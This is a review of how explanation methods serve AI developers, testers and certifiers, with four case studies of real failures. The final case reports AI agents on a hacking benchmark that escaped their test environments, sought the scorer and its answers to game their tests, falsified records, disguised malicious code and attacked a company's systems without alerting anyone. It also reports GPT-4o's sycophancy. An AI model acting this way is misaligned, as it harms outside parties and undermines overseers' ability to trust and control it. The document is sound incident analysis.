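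Many of them used SHAP because it was free and easy to run, although they knew of published criticisms and doubted its reliability. In most cases, explanation methods were not part of the standard development process. One reason was that the expected benefit often seemed too small to justify the cost, especially when an outside client was paying. Projects also failed because the intended audience could not understand the explanations, or because experts had no time to study them. Sometimes nobody involved knew enough about the subject or about AI to check whether a pattern the method found was real.

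The 14 practitioners from 11 companies in *How do ML practitioners perceive explainability?* frequently used SHAP and LIME to understand for themselves how models worked, but typically made tailored explanations for other people. Their recurring difficulties included explaining models to colleagues without technical training and working without a standard approach.

In *From Discovery to Adoption* (2023), 18 practitioners who worked with text at a large technology company had nearly identical difficulties with interpretability methods, even though they did different tasks. The difficulties could come more from the methods than from the tasks. But the practitioners also shared an employer, whose tools and procedures might have caused some of the difficulties.

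Even a correct diagnosis may not lead to a repair. One expert in Fresz and colleagues' study pointed out that developers have no simple way to correct a model through its explanation. If a heat map shows that a classifier relies on a hospital tag, the developer still has to work out how to change the training data. The expert hoped for methods that would let people correct the explanation and feed the correction back into training.

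### Explanations as evidence of safety

Explanations have to meet a higher bar in certification than in development, because other people rely on an independent body's verdict that a product meets a standard. The experts in Fresz and colleagues' study disagreed about whether explanations should play any part in certification. Some expected them to matter little, because they thought the methods could not be robust or complete enough for complex systems. Others, especially those who had used the methods successfully, thought anything that exposes defects belongs in certification, alongside testing and mathematical proof. Almost all of them agreed that nobody can really measure explainability, or at least not without user studies. This is awkward for companies in the European Union, because the EU's AI Act requires an "appropriate" degree of transparency.

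Two experts raised a more basic problem, which is that certifiers normally assume a manufacturer's evidence is correct and check only whether it meets the standard. If a manufacturer submits heat maps to show that its car recognises stop signs by their shape, the maps could be wrong even if the manufacturer is honest, and a different method might highlight something else in the same picture. Either the manufacturer would have to guarantee that its explanations are correct, which Fresz and colleagues think is hardly possible at present, or the certifier would have to learn enough about explanation methods to check the explanations.

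Another expert said that testers of ordinary safety-critical software rely on two assumptions. The first is that inputs fall into classes that the software treats alike, so a test of one input stands for the rest of its class. The second is that a competent programmer will not make completely unpredictable errors. Neither assumption holds for a learned system. Porter and colleagues' car, for example, puts a kerb and a cliff in different classes, although a driver would treat both as the edge of the road. An explanation that reliably showed which inputs the system treats alike would be valuable evidence, but the experts did not think that current methods were reliable enough to provide it.

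### Needs that cut across roles

For *Explainable AI*, Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023) interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems. Only about half wanted explanations, and better ones than they were getting, although the researchers had expected that all of them would.

Participants who were indifferent to explanations still wanted to understand the system. More participants asked about the data than about the system's inner workings. They wanted to know what data a model had learned from, how the data might be biased and whether they matched the current situation. They also wanted to see the system handle more situations, particularly cases near its limits. Most comments concerned how a system worked in general, whereas most explanation methods deal with one output at a time.

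Participants often got this understanding from other people or by experimenting. One sat beside a developer and asked "a lot of dumb questions". The same participant would change an input to see what else changed. LIME does much the same automatically, but a person can choose changes that matter to her work.

Needs varied by role. Trainers had to teach people how a system fails and misleads, as well as how it works. Programme managers wanted vendors they could trust, and developers wanted access to people who knew the work the system was meant to support. Lawyers could accept an opaque system if they could tell when it was entering a grey area. However, all but two participants had experience of more than one role, and people in different roles often wanted the same thing. Hoffman and colleagues therefore caution against assigning one kind of explanation to each type of person.

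Hoffman and colleagues also describe a workshop of people from industry, universities, law and government, which Bhatt and colleagues reported in 2020. Participants wanted people to understand how AI systems fail and how uncertain their outputs are. They also wanted explanations to match the actions a person could take. By that standard, a heat map may be more useful to a developer who can change the training data than to an operator who can only switch the system off.

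Testers hardly feature in this research. Hoffman and colleagues quote a list of interested parties from earlier work that includes developers, operators, ethicists and regulators, and they propose a dozen additions, such as trainers and procurement officers. Neither list includes testers. One participant did say that it was impossible to plan a usability test of a system without knowing how it worked.

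For *An Exploration of Explainability for Internal Stakeholders*, Admekie and Pravin Karthick (2024) interviewed experts and researchers about explainability specifically for developers and testers. They concluded that explanations can guide testing and help with debugging, but that little research has explored how they could improve testing. The interviewees specialised in explainability and in building AI systems, so they may have been more optimistic about explanations than a typical tester.

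### What people can report

Interviews can help establish which tools people use and why they give up on others, but they are not a reliable way to find out whether a tool works. A developer may remember when SHAP revealed an error, but cannot count the errors it missed or say whether reading through the model's wrong answers would have revealed the same one. A developer's satisfaction with a tool is also a poor substitute for a test, since Hase and Bansal found no sign that people predicted a model's behavior better with explanations they rated highly.

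Small samples can also miss a need. If one tester in ten needed a certain kind of explanation, a random sample of 12 testers would have a 28% chance of including no one who needed it (0.9¹² ≈ 0.28), and a sample of 18 would have a 15% chance. The actual samples were not random. Fresz and colleagues, for instance, approached people in their professional networks, and Hoffman and colleagues recruited through their contacts.

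None of Hoffman and colleagues' participants raised "debugability", a need on a long list that other researchers had compiled. Perhaps they did not need explanations for debugging, or perhaps the subject did not come up, since the interviews averaged 23 minutes and the questions were about how people understood the AI systems at work.

People may also struggle to ask for something they have never seen. The interview studies with known dates are from 2023 and 2024, so they cannot show whether newer methods for studying how language models work internally have changed what developers and testers want.

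### What the Department of Defense asks of its testers

The Department of Defense's guidebook on AI-enabled systems, published in February 2025, recommends explanation methods to testers. The department wants people outside the development team to have "visibility," its term for access to information about how a model makes decisions, so that they can judge when the model is trustworthy enough for its purpose.

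Like Porter and colleagues, the department worries that a model might pass its tests by luck, so it wants evidence that the model makes decisions "for the right reasons". It says testers and developers should use visibility early in development to find the cases in which a model is likely to fail, and later to work out how far their test results apply elsewhere.

The guidebook describes several ways to score how much each input matters. A tester can leave out one input, retrain the model and see how much the output changes. The guidebook's version of the Shapley method, on which SHAP is based, requires doing this for every combination of the other inputs, which for 20 inputs means training about a million models (2²⁰). A saliency map requires no retraining, but it is much easier to calculate with access to the model's weights. An independent tester may have neither the weights nor the means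 to retrain.

Retraining can also mislead a tester about the original model. Suppose a car's model detects road edges from both the height of the kerb and its pale colour. If she removes height and retrains, the new model may rely on colour and do just as well. She might conclude that height did not matter, although the original model would fail without it.

LIME requires neither, but the department cautions that it works best when the output is a number, so testers can learn more from a system that reports a confidence score than from one that reports only a label such as "truck" or "tank".

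The guidebook also recommends metamorphic testing, which is useful when nobody knows the correct output for an input. The tester changes the input in a way that should either leave the output unchanged or alter it predictably. If she repaints a kerb grey, the car should still place the edge of the road in the same position. If she mirrors the picture, the edge should move to the other side. If the result isn't what she expected, she knows something is wrong without having to interpret a heat map. But like Adebayo and colleagues' test with the hospital tag, the method works only if the tester has already thought of the cue.

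Finally, the department recommends monitoring models while they are in use, as a flight recorder monitors an aircraft. Developers often remove diagnostic equipment before a system enters service because it adds weight and uses power. The department suggests keeping it, since retraining changes a model's performance in generally unpredictable ways.

Contracts determine how much of this is possible, because developers may refuse testers access, as Porter and colleagues found. The guidebook notes that diagnostic data will be available only if the government contracts for them, and advises testers to explain early what they will need. The data can help testers distinguish between causes of poor performance, including unrepresentative training data, a flawed decision algorithm, bad information reaching that algorithm and poor integration with the rest of the system.

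The department acknowledges that theory has not yet produced practical tools for mapping where a model performs well, and it claims only that input scores give insight into a model's decisions in some cases. It treats explanations as one source of evidence for an "assurance package", a collection of arguments that a system is trustworthy enough for its intended use. The more favourable of Fresz and colleagues' experts had a similar role in mind for explanations.

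The main weakness of this advice is that the guidebook explains how to calculate the scores but not how to use a high score to choose the next test. Its section on visibility also doesn't warn testers that people often misread the results, as participants did in the experiments with planted faults.

### Instruments, searches and safeguards

The Department of Defense's September 2025 guidebook on autonomous systems relies less on explanation methods. It lists ten ways to deal with opaque components, including adversarial testing, continuous testing and cognitive instrumentation, but does not list explanation methods separately. The department hopes the recordings from cognitive instrumentation will let testers distinguish the causes of failure that Haugh and colleagues listed. Where testers cannot understand the recordings, it says explanation tools "may still be needed". For a system built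 around one large network, this leaves the hardest part of diagnosis to explanation methods. The department also warns that the instruments may be costly to build and record more data than anyone can handle.

Some of the ten methods, such as an automated search in a simulator, do not require testers to understand the model. Another, runtime assurance, adds simpler software that monitors the system and can take control if it detects danger. For example, the software could stop a car that approaches the edge of a test area, whatever cue the car was following. This can prevent an accident during a test without explaining why it nearly happened. Someone also has to define the boundaries of safe behaviour, which the guidebook describes as a significant challenge.

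According to the same guidebook, people who design interfaces for autonomous systems can overlook testers. The guidebook recommends controls that let testers change sensor readings, introduce software faults, override the system's decisions and see the results as they happen. These controls would let testers experiment safely and repeatably, and many of Hoffman and colleagues' participants preferred to learn about a system by experimenting.

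The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) covers operational testing, in which testers judge whether a system works in real mission conditions. Among other things, testers must evaluate how well users can predict and interpret the system's actions, including when it leaves the range in which it should perform well. They must also assess whether users can recognise and respond to unexpected behaviour.

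Here the tester is finding out whether users understand the system, with or without an explanation, rather than using an explanation to understand it herself. She could learn this from a simulatability test with real operators, provided that it included enough failures, but not from a questionnaire about trust.

None of this guidance yet covers language models in any depth. The manual excludes generative AI, the kind that produces text or images, and the February guidebook leaves most of that subject to later editions. The guidance therefore gives testers little help in looking for faults like those in the auditing games.

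### Whom explanations serve

The argument for giving explanations to end users is that they have fewer other ways to learn about a model than developers and testers do, so an explanation should help them most. A loan officer, for example, cannot retrain the model or run it on ten thousand other applicants. She has one recommendation to accept or reject, perhaps while the applicant waits. DARPA designed its programme around users like her, and the military manual makes users' ability to predict a system part of the test.

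Most of the experts in Fresz and colleagues' study doubted that current explanation methods serve users well. They thought that an explanation users don't understand just gives them a second opaque system to trust. Some added that specialists such as doctors usually want explanations only in particular cases. Better design might meet these objections, and one expert suggested training users to read explanations. But even a clear explanation can leave users unable to tell whether the output is right.

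Developers report the most success with explanation methods. They know what SHAP calculates, can test its suggestions, and can change the model if a suggestion proves right. They may lose an afternoon to a misleading explanation, but a good one may reveal an error that would otherwise have reached customers. This could explain why the same experts reported successes in development but doubted the methods' value to end users and certifiers. It also fits how the 14 practitioners worked, since they used SHAP and LIME themselves but prepared something else for other people.

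These successes come without a comparison, which weakens the case. In controlled experiments, people given heat maps often failed to identify a shortcut they had no reason to suspect. Developers may therefore be finding mainly the kinds of error they already know to look for. Explanations would still be useful, but more for confirming suspicions than for discovering faults.

The third position is that testers need explanations that nobody has yet built for them. An explanation of one output is too narrow for planning tests, and testers may lack a developer's access. According to Degen and Budnik's lists, testers would instead want reasons for choosing one test over another and an account of which requirements the tests have covered. The department assumes in its guidance that explanation methods can help testers, but does not explain how to use them to plan a test.

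There is little direct evidence for that position. Degen and Budnik's participants discussed an imaginary program, and no study described here followed professional testers as they planned real tests with and without explanations of the model. Testers might also manage without explanations by running automated searches, sampling at random where they know the conditions of use, and protecting the system with runtime assurance. The argument for explanations is strongest when those methods are not enough, for instance when a search has found 200 failures and a commander wants to know which roads to avoid. The tester then needs to know what the failures have in common, which a list of them does not show.

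## How real failures were diagnosed

After a real failure, nobody knows the right diagnosis in advance, as researchers do in experiments with planted faults, and investigators have to work with whatever records and access they can get. Four documented cases show how they did this: software that looked for COVID-19 in chest X-rays, a self-driving test car that killed a pedestrian, a version of ChatGPT that flattered its users, and AI agents that attacked another company's computers. The useful questions in each case are what people expected, what warnings they had, what evidence revealed the cause, and whether an explanation method contributed.

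### X-rays from different hospitals

Early in the pandemic, researchers and radiologists reported that AI systems could accurately detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that recent systems of this kind relied on shortcuts instead of signs of disease. The systems appeared accurate but failed when tested on X-rays from other hospitals.

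Developers had often taken images of patients with COVID-19 from one source and images of other patients from another, a warning sign that DeGrave and colleagues call a "nearly ideal scenario" for learning shortcuts. Suppose every X-ray of a COVID patient comes from hospital A and every other X-ray from hospital B. A network that has learned only to tell the two hospitals' equipment apart will classify every image correctly, including images from A and B that the developers held back for testing. At hospital C, where both groups of patients use the same equipment, it will do no better than guessing.

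A poor result at hospital C shows that there is a problem but not what caused it, since accuracy might also fall because C's patients are less ill. DeGrave and colleagues therefore used explanation methods to find out what the systems relied on. Their heat maps highlighted areas outside the lungs, including the letters that radiographers put on an X-ray to mark left and right. They also used generative networks, which can redraw an X-ray to look like one from the other group. Comparing the two versions shows how the groups differ, including in ways unrelated to disease.

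Explanation methods clearly helped with the diagnosis here. Many participants in Adebayo and colleagues' experiments saw similar heat maps but did not identify the shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues, by contrast, understood the methods, knew how developers had gathered the images, and had seen accuracy fall at other hospitals. They already had good reason to suspect a shortcut, and the heat maps helped them work out which one.

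Explanations can also reveal shortcuts that don't show up in tests at other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues warn that such tests are not enough, because a shortcut may still work at a new hospital. If the new hospital uses a portable X-ray machine for COVID patients and a fixed one for everyone else, a system that relies on differences between the machines' images will score well there too.

However, a reassuring heat map does not prove that a system is sound. *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19* describes a study by Bassi and Attux in which heat maps highlighted areas that radiologists also thought important, but experiments still showed signs of bias in the data.

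Researchers can also look for shortcuts in the data instead of the model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* used networks that were each trained to detect one kind of cue, such as sharpness or contrast. If such a network can separate the COVID X-rays from the others better than chance, the dataset contains a shortcut that any model trained on it could use. COVIDx, an early open collection from computer scientists, contained both the sharpness and contrast shortcuts, while three collections curated by medical professionals contained neither.

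A developer can run this check before training a model, so it helps people anticipate failures as well as diagnose them. But finding a cue in the data does not show that a particular model uses it.

### The last seconds before a crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The automated system was driving, with an operator in the driver's seat. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

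The car detected objects and predicted their paths by combining data from radar, a camera and lidar, which measures distance with laser pulses. Uber expected the operator to take over in an emergency. According to KPBS (2019), the braking system was not designed to avoid an imminent collision.

The self-driving car's records showed that it had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, which ruled out the explanation that it failed to see her in the dark. A person might well assume that explanation after reading Fox Business' *New NTSB report in fatal crash involving self-driving car* (2019), which described the street as dark. But the NTSB noted that the road had street lighting, and radar and lidar do not need light.

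The automated driving system failed to identify the pedestrian correctly or predict her path. According to the NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, the system repeatedly changed her label between "vehicle", "bicycle" and "other", and never labelled her a "pedestrian". Each time the label changed, it stopped using her earlier positions to predict where she was going.

Suppose a system locates an object 6 metres from the car's lane, then 4.5 metres a second later, then 3 metres a second after that. It can calculate that the object will reach the lane in two more seconds. If the object's label then changes and the system ignores the first two positions, it has only the last position, which doesn't show that the object is moving.

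The design also made no allowance for people crossing the road away from a marked crossing. A tester could have discovered this by asking about the design or by moving a dummy across a test track, without knowing anything about the networks that processed the sensor data. Fox Business carried a headline reporting 37 crashes by Uber's self-driving cars in 18 months, but a tester couldn't tell from that total which condition to test next.

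This diagnosis depended on intermediate records of the kind Porter and colleagues recommend, which people could read without feature attribution. The records did not show why the system classified a woman with a bicycle as a vehicle. A heat map might have helped explain that, but Uber did not need the explanation to stop the software from discarding her earlier positions.

Uber also replayed the crash by running the recorded sensor data through revised software, and reported that the new version would have recognised Herzberg in time to brake. This is good evidence that the repair works on the same inputs, but weaker evidence about other pedestrians, because the developers already knew what the software would have to handle in the replay.

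The NTSB formally found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. It also criticised Uber's safety management. These findings are compatible with the technical diagnosis, but addressing them means changing how the company supervises its operators rather than how the software predicts paths.

### An update that users liked

In late April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it used in ChatGPT, expecting a fairly subtle change. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the model instead flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. Researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy.

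OpenAI had three main kinds of evidence about the model's behaviour before the release. Its offline tests, which use fixed sets of questions, generally looked good. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers who had talked to it thought it "felt" slightly off.

The testers had doubts but did not diagnose the failure. Some of them were more concerned about changes in tone and style, and OpenAI had not explicitly asked them to test for sycophancy. The company had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of its pre-release tests measured it. It decided that the positive results from users outweighed the testers' impressions, and later said this was the wrong decision. The software developer Willison (2025), in a blog post about OpenAI's account, thought this decision was the company's biggest mistake.

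The user trial was not fully independent of the model's training. OpenAI's trials use thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as one measure of success, and the update had added the same kind of ratings to the training. A model trained to earn approval will tend to do well in a trial that measures approval. A trial with more users would have measured their preferences more precisely, but would not have shown whether the answers they preferred were good for them.

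During training, OpenAI scores answers using a mixture of reward signals, which measure qualities such as correctness, safety and popularity with users. It thinks the problem arose because the new ratings and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Each change had looked beneficial when tested separately.

A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If one change raises the weight of users' ratings to 20% of the total, the honest answer still scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. A second change that has the same effect on its own will also look safe. But if the two changes together raise the weight to 40%, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.68.

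OpenAI described its diagnosis as an early assessment. It first said that it had focused too much on short-term feedback, as quoted on its user forum in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025). In a fuller account a few days later, it added that the interaction between changes had contributed, and that the model's memory of earlier conversations made sycophancy worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that memory did so generally.

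OpenAI learned of the fault from users' reactions and its own monitoring within two days of the full release. It first reduced the harm by changing the model's standing instructions, then restored the previous version. This removed the symptom but did not establish which part of the update had caused it. To confirm which changes mattered, OpenAI could have retrained the model several times, leaving out a different change each time. In its account, OpenAI does not report such an experiment or any use of explanation methods.

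### What the agents were trying to do

In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, while OpenAI was testing them on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent was supposed to work alone on its own task, but roughly 1,200 communicated on a shared message board, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the incident mainly to a research model that only the company's staff could use.

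Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI missed or failed to act on signs that its models were leaving their test environments. CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports that the behaviour emerged in May. In early July, heavy agent activity caused an outage, after which OpenAI paused some evaluations, made changes and restarted its experiments. Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026) points out that OpenAI learned its agents were responsible for the attack only when it contacted Hugging Face after an internal investigation.

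OpenAI then asked outside researchers to examine what the agents had done and why. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) wrote the resulting report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' actions and written reasoning.

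The investigators used this material to infer the agents' motives, meaning the reasons for acting that best fit what each agent wrote and did, whether or not it had anything like a human wish. They took 100 agents that had joined during the busiest hour and had a language model label every reason that appeared in each transcript, so an agent could have several motives.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
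|---|---|
| Information about the software that would score their tasks, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions to their tasks, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login details | 66 |
| Exploring in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they were supposed to attack | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

The language model had to assign each agent one main motive. This was interest in the scorer for about 60% of agents and interest in solutions or earlier attempts for about 30%. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they think the two motives were often hard to separate. For example, an agent might have wanted records of earlier attempts to learn how the scorer worked.

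Earlier accounts had emphasised solutions. Fortune (2026), for example, reported in July that the models were looking for answers that would let them pass the test. This overlaps with the explanation that they were trying to deceive the scorer, since 89 of the 100 agents showed an interest in solutions or earlier attempts. But the difference matters for prevention, because better protection of the answers might stop agents that are mainly looking for answers, while agents that are mainly trying to deceive the scorer might seek other information about the scoring just as much.

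The agents' actions support the later account. They had already worked out the answers, so stealing a list of them would have gained them little. They kept going because they thought the scorer would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not reached in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have passed by submitting the answers they had.

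An investigator who looked only at how the scoring worked would have struggled to understand their behaviour. The written reasoning and messages revealed the false belief behind it. Of the four cases, this is the one where written reasoning helped most.

The agents' reasoning also matched their actions when they helped one another. Some wrote that an experiment would benefit other agents but not themselves, then ran it despite the risk of failing their own task. Taking that risk is better evidence of wanting to help than a friendly message is. However, one OpenAI researcher noted that the agents had learned in training to collaborate in certain situations, which might explain this behaviour. Wijk and colleagues could not investigate that because the agreed scope excluded how the behaviour had arisen in training.

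The test also contributed to the failure. Its creators estimate that 30% to 40% of the target programs are impossible to attack in the intended way, and the agents that began looking for ways to cheat were usually those with impossible tasks. Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six agents that considered alerting a person, and none did.

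### How sure the investigators were

Wijk and colleagues first checked whether their records were complete. They picked 100 messages at random and used software to look for the agent that had written each one. It found the exact action behind 93 and a likely author for 6 more. They concluded that the agents in their dataset produced well over 95% of the activity on the board. A sample of 100 with one failure cannot rule out a figure slightly below 95%, but it makes a large hidden group of agents unlikely.

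Their earlier datasets had been much less complete. On their first visit, they worked with about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI later estimated that these contained roughly 30% of the relevant agent activity. For the third visit, OpenAI ran a simple search for agents that had used the board and supplied the 1,196 transcripts it found, some of which were duplicates.

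In the larger set, at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, contained records that the agents had falsified, which the investigators had missed on their earlier visits. The falsifications they found were small and obvious experiments, but they could not rule out subtler ones. Porter and colleagues worried about an enemy altering a system's records, whereas here the agents under investigation altered them.

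The investigators also could not read most of the evidence. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens, so GPT-5.6 Sol, another OpenAI model, did most of the analysis. It produced well over a thousand pages, reported some differences between datasets that did not exist, and at one point missed a large amount of data. It also tended to adopt the point of view of the agent it was analyzing. When one agent submitted malicious code with a harmless-sounding description, the model's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

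GPT-5.6 Sol had also powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. Wijk and colleagues saw no sign that it lied in its analysis, but were not confident that they would have noticed. They still judged that they could not have done the work without it in the time they had. They spent six days at OpenAI and used about $400,000 worth of computing, which OpenAI provided for free.

Some conclusions rested on small samples. The investigators examined only 10 to 30 transcripts to see whether agents understood that they were doing something unintended, and found no agent that thought the attack was an intended part of its task. If 5% of agents had thought so, a random sample of 30 would have included none of them 21% of the time (0.95³⁰ ≈ 0.21), and a sample of 10 would have included none 60% of the time.

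The biggest gap was the lack of experiments on the main model. OpenAI had deactivated it after the incident and told the investigators that its own researchers could not use it either. An obvious test would have been to tell some agents that the scorer never reads transcripts and see whether they still joined an attack. If far fewer did, that would suggest the false belief helped cause the behaviour, as well as being a reason the agents gave for it. Without such a test, the account of their motives is plausible and fits several kinds of evidence, but it depends heavily on text that might leave out what influenced them most.

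### Comparing the evidence

| Evidence | X-ray detectors | Tempe crash | GPT-4o | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | Origin of the training images raised suspicion | Labels and predicted paths revealed the mechanism | User feedback revealed the fault | Messages and transcripts revealed what agents did |
| Replay | None needed | Uber tested its repair on the recorded data | None reported | Investigators had no access to the main model |
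| New tests | Other hospitals' X-rays exposed the failure | Less important than the records | No separate test of each training change reported | None on the main model |
| Written reasoning | None | None | None reported | Main evidence of motive |
| Analysis of the model's internals | Heat maps suggested the cues | Records of intermediate steps were readable | None reported | None by the outside investigators |

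Records were important in all four cases, but they did not always reveal the cause. The Tempe records contained the labels and positions that the car's software used in its next calculation, so investigators could follow the error from one step to the next. The agents' transcripts contained reasons in plain English, which are easier to read but might not be what determined the agents' actions. Users' complaints about GPT-4o showed OpenAI that it had a problem but not which training change had caused it.

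New tests mattered most for the X-ray detectors, because their errors did not appear until someone used images from a different source. A tester who had planned that change could have anticipated the failure without heat maps. The heat maps helped investigators work out what to fix. A developer who sees that a system relies on letters at the edge of the image can crop the letters out, although the system may then learn another shortcut from the same data.

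Feature attribution contributed to only one of the four diagnoses, but that proportion is not a reliable estimate of how often it helps in real failures. The Tempe investigators had more direct evidence. OpenAI's problem with GPT-4o developed over whole conversations and involved changes to training, which a heat map of one answer would not have revealed. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators had no access to the main model, so they could not have examined its activations, even if that had been a suitable method.

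### The limits of case reports

Published cases are not a random sample of failures. DeGrave and colleagues set out to examine medical AI with explanation methods, and their paper is well known partly because the methods worked. If 100 developers tried heat maps on puzzling failures and only the 10 who found the cause published their results, readers would see 10 successes and none of the 90 unsuccessful attempts. Developers also seldom publish reports on faults they find in an hour, so the public cases probably overrepresent failures that were difficult, harmful or embarrassing.

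Hindsight also makes warnings look clearer than they were. After the Tempe crash, a pedestrian away from a crossing seems an obvious case to test, but a tester in 2017 would have had to pick it from a very long list of possible cases. OpenAI now regards its expert testers' unease about GPT-4o as an important clue. Its account does not include how often testers had felt the same about updates that turned out well. Suppose they have doubts about half of all updates, including every bad one, and one update in ten is bad. Delaying every update they doubt would then hold up four good ones for each bad one. That might still be worth doing, but a single bad update is not enough evidence to decide.

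The investigators' independence varied too. The NTSB is a public agency, and it released more than 400 pages of documents before its final meeting on the crash. DeGrave and colleagues studied a kind of system that others had promoted, so they had no obvious reason to protect its reputation. For GPT-4o, the public must rely mainly on the account of OpenAI, which released the model. OpenAI admits a serious mistake in it, which makes the account more credible, but outsiders cannot check how the company weighed the evidence.

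OpenAI brought in outside help for the Hugging Face incident, including the security company CrowdStrike, which checked OpenAI's understanding of what the models had done. Wijk and colleagues accepted no payment, but OpenAI chose the dates they could examine and could remove confidential information from their report. The investigators stand by their conclusions, but acknowledge that their wish not to discourage other companies from inviting outsiders in affected some drafting and redaction decisions.

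Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) drew attention to the limited dates. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* criticised OpenAI's terms and called for access like the NTSB's, required by law if companies refuse.

OpenAI's own report on the incident drew partly on the outside investigation, so it was not a fully separate check. The outside investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication. The report concludes that safeguards OpenAI uses in its products would have detected the incident as unsafe. Wijk and colleagues thought one set of safeguards, which OpenAI had turned off for the tests, would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. But assessing those safeguards was outside their agreed scope, so OpenAI's broader claim still needs independent confirmation.

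Their scope also excluded what in training produced the behaviour, which is the question a developer most needs to answer. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, METR wants future investigators to determine whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's planned changes would reliably remove the cause. METR acknowledges that a full investigation could take weeks or months.
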